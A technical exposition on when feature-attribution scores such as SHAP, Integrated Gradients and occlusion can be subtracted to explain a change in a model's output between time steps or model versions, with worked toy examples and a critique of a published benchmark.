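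On the earlier window of the toy model, the newer reading has the larger effect on its own, so the scores are 0 and 6. On the later window they are 0 and 8. Matching the scores by measurement and subtracting the earlier from the later gives 0, −6 and +8. When the same method explains g directly, the measurement 3 has the largest effect on its own, −3, and the method also assigns it both interaction effects, +6 and −3. These add up to 0, and the three scores are 0, 0 and 2.

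Both sets of scores add up to 2, but the subtracted scores show a large rise and a large fall that nearly cancelled, while the direct explanation attributes the entire change to the newest measurement. An analyst who checked only the total would see no sign of a problem.

Occlusion, the method that Hemmat and Fatemi use to compare model versions, has the opposite weakness. On the earlier window, the output falls from 6 to 3 when a is removed and to 0 when b is removed, so the scores are 3 and 6. They add up to 9 instead of 6 because both include the product ab, which equals 3.

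On the later window, the scores are 6 and 8. The differences by measurement are −3, 0 and +8, and running occlusion on g gives the same three numbers, so linearity holds. But the differences sum to 5, while the output rose by only 2. The sum is 3 too high because it counts the growth in the product, from 3 to 6, one time too many.

Likewise, an effect that needs k features together appears in k occlusion scores, so the sum of the scores counts it k times. If features can substitute for one another, the sum is too small instead. For example, Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output reaches its maximum when either of two inputs is on. With both on, removing either one changes nothing, so occlusion gives both inputs a score of zero.

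| | Complete | Not complete |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | Integrated Gradients, or Shapley values, with one fixed baseline: the subtracted scores explain g and sum to the change | Occlusion: the subtracted scores explain g but need not sum to the change |
| **Not linear** | The rule that gives interactions to the feature with the larger effect alone: the subtracted scores sum to the change but need not explain g | Learned masks: no guarantee of either |

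Sun and Sundararajan discuss a method with both properties that explains the new and old states separately, each relative to zero, and subtracts the old explanation from the new one. They accept the result as a valid attribution because it adds up to the change. But they object that it describes a change from the old values down to zero and then up to the new values, and ignores how the formula behaves between the old and new values.

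In their spending example, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline splits the product of three inputs equally, so each input gets 30 in the new state and 1.33 in the old one. Subtraction therefore assigns 28.67 each to the amount, the price and the exchange rate. Running Integrated Gradients directly from the old values to the new ones assigns about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate. Both splits add up to 86, but only the direct one reflects that the price rose twelvefold while the amount rose by a quarter. Subtraction would give the exchange rate a third of the change even if the rate had not moved.

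As with the toy model's unchanged measurement, subtracted scores do not measure the effect of an input's own movement.

### Two model versions and the base value

For two time steps of one model, the output on the baseline cancels because both windows go through the same function. Two versions of a model can return different outputs on the same baseline. Completeness gives

sum of B's scores = f_B(x) − f_B(x′)

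sum of A's scores = f_A(x) − f_A(x′),

and subtracting leaves

sum of the differences = [f_B(x) − f_A(x)] − [f_B(x′) − f_A(x′)].

The differences therefore sum to the change at the input minus the change at the baseline, or g(x) − g(x′). This is ordinary completeness for the difference function g.

Suppose the hospital replaces the toy model, f_A(a, b) = ab + b, with f_B(a, b) = ab + 2b + 1. At a = 1 and b = 3, the output rises from 6 to 10. With a zero baseline, A's scores are 1.5 and 4.5, and B's are 1.5 and 7.5. The differences are 0 and 3, which sum to 1 less than the rise in output. The remaining 1 comes from the constant that the new version adds to every output. This constant doesn't depend on any feature, so a complete method with the null-feature property can't attribute it to one.

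Listing the base value as a separate term restores the balance:

| | Base value | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Version B | 1 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| B minus A | +1 | 0 | +3 | +4 |

Lundberg and Lee's form of the equation already includes the base value, φ₀, so anyone who stores it with the other scores can subtract it too. A display that shows only the features would leave a quarter of this change unexplained. If an update instead raised every patient's risk by five percentage points, all the feature differences would be zero and the entire change would come from the base value.

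Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the output is close to zero, because the scores then divide up almost the whole output. This helps less when comparing two versions of a model, because the baseline output then has to be small relative to the change. If the two versions output 0.01 and 0.03 on the baseline, both values are close to zero, but the difference between them is as large as a 0.02 change in a patient's risk.

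The base term also remains when the model and the window change together. With a single model, it reappears if the baseline changes between time steps, which is a problem for Integrated Gradients when it uses recent observations as the baseline.

### Probabilities and log-odds

The scores sum to a change in whatever output the method explained. Kim and colleagues define the model's output as a probability, so their theorem divides up a change in probability. Many explanations instead use the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Their scores sum to a change in log-odds, and no single factor converts them to percentage points.

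For example, a rise in risk from 1% to 2% is a change of about 0.70 in log-odds. The same increase in log-odds takes a 50% risk to about 67%. A patient's chart could therefore show identical change attributions for a rise of 1 percentage point and a rise of 17.

There are still good reasons to use log-odds. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a model that adds two inputs and converts the total to a probability, with zero as the reference for both. When the inputs are 50 and 0, the probability is practically 1, compared with 0.5 at the reference, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. When both inputs are 100, the probability is still practically 1, so the scores are 0.25 each. The first input's score has halved even though the evidence from it has doubled. They recommend explaining the log-odds to avoid this.

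Subtracting the attributions for those two states gives −0.25 and +0.25 on the probability scale, which sum to zero because the probability did not change. On the log-odds scale, the differences are +50 and +100. A clinician who wants to know why the displayed risk did not move needs the probability scores, while an engineer checking which inputs pushed harder on the model needs the log-odds scores.

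An analyst can make log-odds scores add up to the change in probability by multiplying them all by the same factor. But that factor depends on both states, so the rescaled scores for consecutive steps no longer add up to the score for the whole change. Suppose a patient's risk goes from 1% to 2% and then to 50%, and heart rate contributes +0.7 to the log-odds change in the first step and −0.7 in the second. Its contribution over both steps is zero, but the rescaled contributions are about +1 and −8.6 percentage points, which add up to −7.6.

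A related problem arises in models with several classes, which usually compute a raw score for each class and then convert all the scores to probabilities together. Adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If retraining shifts the scores this way, the change attribution for one class's raw score includes a shift that has no effect on the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest correcting for this by subtracting each feature's average attribution over all classes from its attribution for each class. This correction is linear, so an analyst can apply it before or after comparing the versions, but it requires stored attributions for every class.

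### Small changes and larger errors

Most software computes attributions approximately, and subtracting them makes the error larger relative to the result. Suppose a patient's risk rises from 0.50 to 0.52, and the model returns 0 on the baseline. If the stored scores sum to 0.505 for the earlier state and 0.515 for the later one, each total is off by 0.005, or about 1%. The subtracted scores then sum to 0.01, half of the true change. If the errors were reversed, they would sum to 0.03, 50% more than the true change.

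Changes this small are common in monitoring. In Kim and colleagues' test on intensive-care records, removing the 50 observations that Integrated Gradients ranked highest moved the predicted change by a total of only 0.013. An analyst should therefore compare any gap in the sum with the size of the change, because a gap that looks negligible next to the output may be as large as the change itself.

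Running the method on g does not necessarily help. If the software approximates Integrated Gradients with a fixed set of steps along the line, the approximation is also linear, so explaining g directly gives the same error as subtracting the two explanations. If the software samples points at random instead, using the same draws for both states lets subtraction remove much of the error, as with LIME.

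Subtraction keeps the total error smaller over long periods. When a nurse adds up 24 hourly changes, each intermediate attribution is added once and subtracted once, so its error cancels. Only the errors in the first and last attributions remain, so the total is off by at most 0.01 if each stored sum is off by at most 0.005. With 24 independent runs on g, each off by 0.005, the error could reach 0.12.

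An exact total does not prove that the individual scores are accurate, because some algorithms impose the total. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression to the model's outputs with different sets of features present. It constrains the regression to match the base value and the total, so even a rough estimate from a small sample sums correctly. If it gives heart rate 0.01 too much, the other features together get 0.01 too little. These errors cancel, so checking the sum cannot detect them, even when 0.01 is half of the change being explained.

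### How far occlusion misses the sum in practice

Hemmat and Fatemi measured the gap between subtracted occlusion scores and the actual change in output. They trained five kinds of classifier on three small standard datasets, which cover breast tumours, wines and handwritten digits. For each kind they made three pairs of versions that differ in a setting, such as the depth of the trees, which gives 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 comparisons. Their conservation error for a pair is the average, over up to 256 test inputs, of

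| sum of (φ_B − φ_A) − (f_B(x) − f_A(x)) |.

A value of zero means that the differences add up to the change for every input tested. The averages vary enormously between kinds of classifier:

| Classifier | Output explained | Mean conservation error ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw score | 0.53 ± 0.77 |
| Support vector machine | Raw score | 0.94 ± 2.15 |
| Gradient boosting | Raw score | 5.00 ± 3.38 |
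| Nearest neighbours | Log-odds | 17.97 ± 27.20 |
| Random forest | Log-odds | 29.61 ± 21.20 |

The random forests' mean error of 29.61 is large even compared with their score differences, whose absolute values sum to 36.23 on average. For a pair of breast-tumour forests, one with unlimited depth and one limited to five levels, the error is 62.33 and the absolute differences sum to 78.55.

Hemmat and Fatemi attribute the large errors on the breast-tumour data to interactions between features, which occlusion counts more than once. These interactions probably explain part of the errors, but the output scale also inflates them. A random forest's probability is an average over its trees, and it can be exactly 1, where the log-odds is infinite. Their formula adds a constant of 10⁻⁹ to keep the log-odds finite, so a probability of 1 becomes a log-odds of about 20.7. If one tree in a hundred switches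 its vote, the probability falls to 0.99 and the log-odds to 4.6.

One tree voting differently from the rest can therefore produce an occlusion score of 16.1. If removing any one of five features has this effect, the five scores add up to about 81, although the forest's log-odds cannot fall by more than 41.4. Nearest-neighbour classifiers have the same problem, since all five neighbours often belong to the same class. The errors for these two classifiers cannot be compared with the 0.94 for support vector machines, whose raw scores have different units.

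The error for logistic regression has another source. The model's raw score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, with no interactions, so occlusion is complete for each version. The differences in attributions therefore sum to the change in score at the input minus the change at the baseline. The conservation error compares this sum with the change at the input alone, so by the paper's definitions the whole 0.53 must come from leaving out the change at the baseline.

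This also affects Hemmat and Fatemi's advice to check the result with a method such as Integrated Gradients when the error is high. Integrated Gradients would remove the double counting, but the error would still be nonzero whenever the two versions have different outputs at the baseline. For the toy update from ab + b to ab + 2b + 1, the conservation error would be 1, even though the Integrated Gradients scores are exactly right. Adding the difference in base values to the error formula would fix this.

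Five of the 45 pairs have an error of exactly zero. The settings suggest that this is simply because each of the five consists of the same model twice. Hemmat and Fatemi instead present these pairs as evidence that occlusion can conserve the change perfectly when an update is only cosmetic.

Three of the five are nearest-neighbour classifiers, one on each dataset. According to the online documentation for Delta-Audit, the two versions differ only in the algorithm that searches for the neighbours. Both algorithms find the exact nearest neighbours, so, apart from ties, they return the same neighbours and the predictions are identical.

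The fourth pair is two support vector machines trained on the breast-tumour data with two settings for gamma, the parameter that controls how quickly a training example's influence fades with distance. In scikit-learn, the Python library used for the experiments, one setting is 1 divided by the number of features, and the other also divides by the variance of the data. Hemmat and Fatemi rescaled every feature to a variance of 1, so both settings give the same gamma.

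The last pair consists of random forests on the wine data. The number of features considered at each split is the square root of the total in one version and the base-2 logarithm of the total in the other. With 13 features these are 3.61 and 3.70, and scikit-learn rounds both down to 3. Since the random seed was also the same, the forests should be identical. The other datasets support this. On the breast-tumour data, which has 30 features, the two rules give 5 and 4, and the error for the same pair of settings is 40.45.

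When two models are identical, every score difference is zero and so is the change in output. Any attribution method that always gives the same scores for the same model would therefore pass this test, even if those scores were arbitrary. The five zeros are a useful check that the software does not introduce spurious differences, but they are not evidence that occlusion's score differences sum to the change in output when the models differ.

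The two gamma settings should also give the same model on the wine data, apart from rounding in the last decimal places. Yet Hemmat and Fatemi count this pair among the large structural changes, and report a correlation of 0.956 between the size of its score differences and the size of its output change. If the models are the same, this correlation only relates rounding errors in the scores to rounding errors in the output.

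## Which SHAP variants are linear and complete

Kim and colleagues list "SHAP variants" first among the methods whose scores can be subtracted. These variants all use the same formula from game theory, but they replace absent features in different ways and estimate the result with different algorithms. Whether subtraction works depends on both choices.

### The Shapley formula

A Shapley value starts from a value function v, which gives the model's output v(S) when the method reveals only the features in a set S. For n features, the score of feature i is

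φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features in S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

With two features there are two orders, each with weight one half. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, picture them as two routes from the baseline to the input, one changing the first feature first and the other changing the second. On the toy model's earlier window, with a = 1, b = 3 and zeros for absent features, v is 0 with no features, 0 with a alone, 3 with b alone and 6 with both. The scores are

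φ_a = ½(6 − 3) + ½(0 − 0) = 1.5

φ_b = ½(6 − 0) + ½(3 − 0) = 4.5.

The formula only multiplies the values of v by fixed weights and adds them up, so it is linear in v. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) states this for any weighted sum of value functions. Within one order, each feature's credit is the change in v when that feature is added to the ones before it, so the credits add up to v with all features minus v with none. Averaging over orders doesn't change that total. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) lists this property as the efficiency axiom.

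Both properties concern the value function v, but an analyst wants them to hold for the model f. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the usual justification for SHAP conflates v with f. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with certain good properties, but the proof takes v as given, and v can be built from a model in many ways. For scores to be linear in the model, the value function of αF + βG must equal α times the value function of F plus β times that of G, and the algorithm that estimates the scores must preserve this linearity.

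### One baseline or many

The simplest value function, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, fills in every absent feature from a single baseline input x′:

v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere).

In baseline SHAP, the value v(S) of a feature set S is the model's output at one fixed point, which takes the features in S from the input x and the rest from the baseline x′. The output of f + g at that point is the output of f plus the output of g, so v is linear in the model. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), and a feature that does not affect the model's output gets zero.

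Marginal Shapley values, also called interventional, use a background dataset instead, usually a sample of the training data. They copy the known feature values into every background row and average the model's outputs. This is the same as computing Baseline Shapley scores with each row as the baseline and averaging them, so marginal Shapley values are also linear and give zero to features the model ignores. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output on the background dataset.

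Both states need the same background rows. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) cites the SHAP documentation's recommendation of 100 to 1,000 rows. Suppose a model's output has a standard deviation of 0.2 across patients, and each state gets its own random sample of 100 rows. Each background average then has a standard error of 0.02, and the two averages typically differ by about 0.03. For a patient whose risk rises from 0.50 to 0.52, that difference is larger than the change being explained. If both states share the same rows, the difference is zero because the model's average over those rows is the same for both.

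An analyst may not notice that the background rows differ, because the software sometimes draws the sample itself. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a log message, added in version 0.52.0 in May 2026, that appears when the software sub-samples the background data. Choosing the rows once and storing them with the scores is safer.

The explanations of the two states must also use the rows in the same way. Some implementations keep each row intact, while others shuffle every column separately, which removes the correlations between features. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model x₁x₂ and data in which both features are 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half. The average output is 0.5 with intact rows and 0.25 with shuffled columns. The model outputs 1 for the input (1, 1), so the scores add up to 0.5 with intact rows and 0.75 with shuffled columns.

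Real patient records are awkward to use as a background for two time steps. If the toy model's background is a single record with consecutive readings of 0, 1 and 0, an analyst can cut it into windows in two ways.

- Using the window (0, 1) for both states is the mismatched baseline from the earlier sections: the differences add up to 2, the true change, but do not match the attribution of g.
- Moving the background along with the patient gives (0, 1) for the earlier state and (1, 0) for the later one. The differences are −2, −1 and +6, which do match the attribution of g on that record. But they add up to 3, because the model returns 1 on the first background window and 0 on the second.

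The analyst can avoid the choice only by using a background that doesn't change over time. For example, each background row could hold one patient's average heart rate and blood pressure, repeated for every hour. A large background of real records is a reasonable compromise if the analyst moves the windows, because the model's average output over many patients may hardly change from one hour to the next, even though its output for individual records will.

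### Conditional expectations

Lundberg and Lee's own definition of SHAP uses neither of these value functions. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

If the method has revealed a high heart rate, the average covers only patients with a high heart rate, whose blood pressure probably also differs from the population's. Lundberg and Lee then simplify the calculation with two assumptions. If the features are independent, the conditional average equals the marginal one. If the model is also linear in its inputs, the marginal average equals the model's output when every feature is set to its mean. Many tools called SHAP compute one of these simplified versions. The conditional version is still widely used, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as the standard in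 the field.

The conditional version is linear for a fixed data distribution, because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations. Sundararajan and Najmi nevertheless report a "failure of linearity", and their example shows how this failure arises when windows differ.

Sundararajan and Najmi's example has two features, x and y. Nearly all rows are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and the input to explain is a very rare row, (5, 5). For the model y², the output is 25 and the average is about 2.5. They treat this as a model with one feature, so y gets the whole difference of 22.5. They also treat a second model, which returns x, as having one feature, so y gets nothing. For the sum of the two models, they use both features. Learning either value identifies the rare row, so x and y each get 13.25, half the difference between the output of 30 and the average of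 3.5. Since y's attributions for the separate models add up to 22.5 rather than 13.25, they conclude that linearity fails.

If both features take part in all three calculations, however, y gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25, so linearity holds. The scores instead violate the condition that adding a feature the model ignores must not change the other features' scores. Including x lowers y's score for the model y² from 22.5 to 11.25. Sundararajan and Najmi also found large failures of linearity for a model made of two small decision trees. If they explained each tree using only the features it uses, the cause was probably the same.

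*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) similarly argues that such value functions fail these axioms when the axioms refer only to the model. It restates the null-feature axiom to cover both the model and the data distribution.

### Conditional scores for two model versions

Explanations of two versions of a model can be subtracted if both versions have the same features and the same assumed distribution, but the result can be strange. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that returns 10x₂ and ignores x₁. Among 100 observations, only one has an x₁ of 5, and its x₂ is 1. The paper averages the model's output over the rows that match the known features, so knowing x₁ alone is enough to predict this row's output of 10. Knowing x₂ alone is also enough, so each feature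 gets an attribution of about 5.

Suppose an update changes the model to 12x₂. Each feature now gets about 6, so each gets about half of the rise from 10 to 12. Running the method on the difference function, 2x₂, gives the same answer. The subtraction is linear and complete, yet it gives half the change to a feature that neither model uses. Filom and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP always gives unused features zero, but that conditional SHAP is guaranteed to do so only for features that are independent of the others.

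Sundararajan and Najmi also found the problem in real data. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used three of the ten features. The other seven still got nonzero conditional scores. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, so that no two patients shared a value, every feature got the same score. In such a case, the total stays exact, but the differences carry no information about which features the update affected.

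To avoid this, practitioners smooth their estimates of the conditional averages, and the choice of estimator determines whether the scores stay linear. Zhao and colleagues describe two options based on neural networks. The first learns the distribution of the data and generates plausible values for the missing features. An analyst can train this generator once and use the same generated values for both model versions, which keeps the scores linear. The second trains a surrogate network to predict the model's output from whatever features are known. Each version needs its own surrogate, and the difference between the two trained surrogates is not guaranteed to equal a surrogate trained on the difference between the two versions' outputs.

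There is still a good argument for conditional scores in this setting. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ measure the same quantity in different units, and x₁ is always twice x₂. The models 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂ therefore return the same output on every input that can occur. For the input (2, 1), both return 21. With both feature means at zero, the marginal scores for x₁ and x₂ are 20 and 1 under the first model and 2 and 19 under the second. If an update replaced the first model with the second, subtracting the marginal scores would give −18 and +18, although no patient's output would change. The conditional scores are 10.5 for each feature under both models, so their difference is zero.

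The better answer depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know whether the model now depends on a different sensor, because either sensor could break, needs −18 and +18, while a clinician who wants to know whether the update treats patients differently needs the zeros.

### Conditional scores for two time steps

Conditional scores have a more serious problem when the windows differ. If a model returns only its newest reading, its output on the same series 1, 3, 2 falls from 3 to 2. In this example, the readings follow a normal distribution with mean zero and constant variance, and the best forecast of each reading is half the previous reading.

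On the earlier window, the expected output given only the older reading is 0.5, so v is 0 with no features, 0.5 with the older reading alone and 3 whenever the newer reading is known. The scores are 0.25 for the older reading and 2.75 for the newer one. On the later window they are 0.75 and 1.25. Running the method on g requires expectations over all three readings. For example, if the middle reading is missing, its expected value is 0.4 times the sum of its neighbours.

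| Measurement | Marginal, by either route | Conditional, subtracted | Conditional, run on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| 3 | −3 | −2.00 | −1.64 |
| 2 | +2 | +1.25 | +0.76 |
| Sum | −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

All three columns have the right total. The two conditional columns disagree because g uses the newest measurement, the 2, to attribute the earlier output. The 2 is correlated with the 3 before it, so over all three readings it gets 0.45 of the earlier output, even though the model computed that output before the 2 was measured. A live monitor cannot store such a score, because it would have to revise the attribution of every past state whenever a new reading arrived.

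The subtracted column is not the method's explanation of g, and linearity does not support it. One could still defend the column on the ground that each stored attribution uses only what was known at the time.

### Two kinds of Tree SHAP

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, such as whether heart rate is above 100, until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. Large models for tabular data often add up the numbers from hundreds of trees. Tree SHAP is a family of fast algorithms for explaining these models, and different versions use different value functions, of which there are two. *Unifying Local and Global Model Explanations by Functional Decomposition* (2022) describes the Tree SHAP value function as interventional, whereas *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) describes an algorithm that approximates conditional expectations from the tree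 itself.

Filom and colleagues describe both variants. The interventional one, which they list as the default, uses a background dataset to estimate marginal Shapley values, so everything above about marginal scores applies to it.

The path-dependent variant needs no background data. When it reaches a test on a feature that is present, it follows the branch that the input takes. When the feature is absent, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training examples that went each way. This was meant to approximate the conditional version, but Filom and colleagues show that it approximates neither the conditional nor the marginal version, even with very large datasets.

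Filom and colleagues demonstrate this with two trees that compute the same function. The output is 2.03 if x₂ is negative. Otherwise it is 1 if x₁ is negative and 2 if x₁ is positive. One tree tests x₂ first and the other tests x₁ first. They choose data for which the two trees score almost equally on the usual training criteria, so a small change in the training data could lead to either tree.

With their numbers, the average output is 1.74. For an input with a negative x₁ and a positive x₂, both trees return 1, and the path-dependent scores are as follows.

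| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that tests x₂ first | −0.49 | −0.25 | −0.74 |
| Tree that tests x₁ first | −0.29 | −0.45 | −0.74 |
| Change if the second replaces the first | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

If a hospital retrained its model and got the second tree, it would see two sizeable changes in the scores that cancel each other, even though the model's output is the same for every possible patient. About 27% of the training data falls in this region. Marginal scores are the same for both trees, so their difference is zero.

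The path-dependent variant is linear in the trees but not in the function the trees compute. Filom and colleagues define its value function for a set of trees as the sum of the value functions of the individual trees. If an analyst builds the difference function by putting the second tree and a negated copy of the first into one model, the algorithm returns +0.20 and −0.20, in agreement with subtraction. This model always returns zero, but if the analyst replaces it with an equivalent single leaf, the algorithm returns zeros instead.

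This weakness does not matter when comparing two time steps of one model, because the trees and the weights at every test are the same for both windows. A feature that appears in no tree gets a score of zero and does not affect the other scores, and the base value in both states is the model's average output on the training data. An analyst can therefore treat the two windows as two sets of trees with different measurements as inputs, and subtraction gives exactly the scores the algorithm would give for the combined set. This makes path-dependent Tree SHAP a sound choice for monitoring, though it is a poor choice for comparing retrained models.

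Changes in the software can also look like changes in the model. SHAP version 0.47.1 corrected wrong scores for missing data in some tree models, and version 0.52.0 corrected totals for some multi-class models on GPUs. If a monitor stored one state's scores before such a correction and the other's after it, the difference between them would include the effect of the correction. Recomputing the stored scores after an upgrade avoids this.

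### Boosted trees

Gradient boosting builds a model by adding trees one round at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The earlier trees normally stay unchanged, so the model after 150 rounds equals the model after 100 rounds plus 50 new trees. The difference function is the sum of those 50 trees.

Filom and colleagues show that marginal scores add up across trees, and path-dependent scores do so by definition. The change attribution between rounds 100 and 150 is therefore the sum of the scores for the 50 added trees, and the first 100 don't need to be explained. Both kinds of Tree SHAP pass the test because no tree is replaced.

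As with any two versions of a model, the scores don't include the change in the base value. For a classifier, they are in log-odds. A feature that none of the added trees splits on gets a score of exactly zero, so the scores also show which features the extra training did not use.

This also saves a lot of computation. The number of evaluations needed to calculate Shapley values directly from the formula doubles with every added feature. Filom and colleagues observe that each tree usually tests only some of the features, and that the marginal scores for a tree depend only on those. In models built with the CatBoost library, for instance, a tree cannot test more features than it has levels, and the library's documentation recommends 6 to 10 levels.

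A random forest needs one more step because its output is the average over its trees, not their sum. When a forest grows from 100 to 150 trees, each old tree's weight falls from 1/100 to 1/150. The output changes by one third of the difference between the new trees' average output and the old trees' average output. By linearity, the correct scores for this change are one third of the difference between the two groups' average scores, so they depend on the old trees as well as the new ones.

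### Kernel SHAP

SHAP values usually have to be estimated for models other than trees. The intensive-care model takes 1,536 readings, and no computer can evaluate all 2¹⁵³⁶ sets of them. Each estimator therefore samples sets or orders of readings, and sampling can break linearity or completeness even if the value function has both.

Kernel SHAP, the constrained regression from the previous section, samples sets of features, called coalitions, and evaluates v on each. For M features, Lundberg and Lee give a coalition of size s the weight

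(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, for example, a coalition of one or three features has weight 1/4, and a pair has weight 1/8. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which imposes the exact sum at any sample size.

To see that the estimate is also linear, let Z record which features each sampled coalition contains, W hold the weights, y hold the values of v minus the base value, and T be the required total. With A = ZᵀWZ and c = ZᵀWy, the solution is

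φ = A⁻¹(c − λ1), where λ = (1ᵀA⁻¹c − T) / (1ᵀA⁻¹1)

and 1 is a column of ones. The model enters only through c and T, and both are linear in v. If two model versions share the sampled coalitions and the background rows, subtracting their estimates gives exactly the estimate for the difference function. If each version draws its own coalitions, the two results agree only as the samples grow.

Comparing time steps is harder. Two windows an hour apart together cover 1,568 readings, so a run on g draws coalitions from a larger set and weights them differently than a run on one window. As the number of sampled coalitions grows, running on g and subtracting two single-window runs approach the same scores, provided that the background meets the conditions above. With few samples, the scores can differ noticeably, although both methods give scores that sum to the exact total.

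Kernel SHAP also loses linearity if it selects features. Lundberg and Lee tested it with a debiased lasso, a regression that drops features with small effects, on a decision tree that used only 3 of 100 features. Selection makes sense there because it focuses the sample on the features that matter. But two versions of a model may keep different features, which causes the same error as selection in LIME. Checking the sum of the attributions would not reveal the error, because the constraint on that sum can still make it exact.

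### Sampling orders

A more direct way to estimate Shapley values is to draw random orders, reveal the features in each order and average the credits. For the toy model's earlier window, revealing a first gives 0 to a and 6 to b, while revealing b first gives 3 to each. Either order alone gives a poor estimate of the Shapley values, 1.5 and 4.5, but its credits still add up to 6. In every order, the intermediate outputs cancel when the credits are added, so the sum is exact even with a single sampled order.

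That holds only if all features share the sampled orders. The older method of Shapley sampling values, as Lundberg and Lee describe it, estimates each feature's score separately. It might use the order that starts with a for a's score and the order that starts with b for b's score, giving 0 and 3, which add up to 3 instead of 6.

Attributions computed with a single feature order are linear and complete and give ignored features zero, which are all the properties that subtraction needs. Averaging over any number of orders preserves these properties. Sundararajan and Najmi use a single order to refute Lundberg and Lee's claim that only Shapley values satisfy their three axioms. For a model that multiplies three features, all equal to 1, a fixed order gives the whole output to the last feature. This explanation is arbitrary, but it satisfies the three axioms.

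For two model versions, it is enough to use the same orders for both. For two time steps, an analyst can draw a single order for the whole stream of measurements, which Kernel SHAP does not allow. Suppose the order for the toy series is 1, 3, 2. On the earlier window, measurements 1 and 3 get credits of 0 and 6. On the later window, measurements 3 and 2 get 0 and 8. The differences for measurements 1, 3 and 2 are 0, −6 and +8, and revealing the measurements to g in that order gives the same credits.

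This works because a measurement outside a window never affects that window's output, so only the order of the measurements inside it matters. A monitor can give each measurement a random number when it arrives and sort by those numbers in every window. To average over 100 orders, it stores 100 random numbers per measurement. Subtracting one stored attribution from another then gives exactly the estimate for their difference function. If the monitor instead drew a new order every hour, the totals would still be exact, but each score in the difference would contain noise from two unrelated samples.

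### Gradient SHAP

Gradient SHAP, which Kim and colleagues call GradSHAP, applies to models whose output changes smoothly with the inputs, such as neural networks. It draws a baseline from a background set and a random point on the straight line from that baseline to the input. It then multiplies the model's gradient for each feature at that point by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values, and averages over many draws. In expectation, this gives Integrated Gradients scores averaged over the background, which can differ from Shapley values.

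The total is right only in expectation. On the toy model's earlier window with a zero baseline, the point at fraction t along the line gives scores of 3t for a and 3t + 3 for b. Their sum, 6t + 3, averages 6, but a single draw of t = 0.2 gives 4.2 and one of t = 0.9 gives 8.4.

On the later window, the sum is 12t + 2, which averages 8. If one run draws t = 0.2 for the earlier window and another draws t = 0.9 for the later one, the sums are 4.2 and 12.8, and the apparent change is 8.6 instead of 2. Using t = 0.9 for both gives a change of 4.4. Shared draws make the subtraction linear and usually reduce the error, but only many draws bring the apparent change close to 2.

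Kim and colleagues ran into a different error on g, where the two windows had different baselines. If the earlier window has baseline B₁ and the later one B₂, the scores add up to the change in output plus f(B₁) − f(B₂). Drawing more samples from the same two baselines would not remove the extra term. The toy background of 0, 1 and 0 produces this error, with scores that add up to 3 when the output changes by 2.

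Their remedy is to run the method twice on f with a shared baseline, which makes f(B₁) − f(B₂) zero. They write that this preserves completeness, which is true apart from the random error from sampling points along the line. The scores match the attribution of g only if the shared baseline is also constant over time.

A monitor that reuses scores across many pairs would also have to use the same baselines for every state it stores. Kim and colleagues' implementation takes 0.18 seconds per explanation, so reuse would save little time for a single patient, but it would save more for a hospital that compares each hour with many earlier ones.

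Deep SHAP, another variant for neural networks, combines Shapley values with DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer rules. Whether its scores can be subtracted depends on those rules.

### DeltaSHAP

DeltaSHAP divides a change among only the newest measurements, without subtracting attributions. Each score is the average effect of adding one new measurement to those already in the record, which Kim and colleagues estimate by Shapley value sampling.

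The method evaluates the model only on observed combinations of measurements, so it doesn't need a generator to fill in missing values. In a test on intensive-care records, Kim and colleagues report that it improved explanation quality by 62% over existing methods and reduced computing time by 33%.

The method is faster, but its scores for one comparison can't be reused for another. Suppose a model raises an alarm, with an output of 1, only if both heart rate and lactate are high. A high heart rate reading arrives at nine o'clock and a high lactate reading at ten. The hourly scores are 0 for heart rate and 1 for lactate. If the method treats both measurements as new and explains the change from eight to ten in one calculation, each gets 0.5. Adding the hourly scores therefore gives the right total, but not the method's own explanation of the longer change. A score for one hour also does not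 measure what the same measurement contributes to a later comparison, after its effect has changed.

The scores can still be compared between two versions of a model. For the same hour and the same new measurements, they are Shapley values of the model's outputs, so subtracting them shows how much more the lactate result contributed to the new version's output. This requires both runs to sample the same orderings of the measurements and to leave the scores unscaled.

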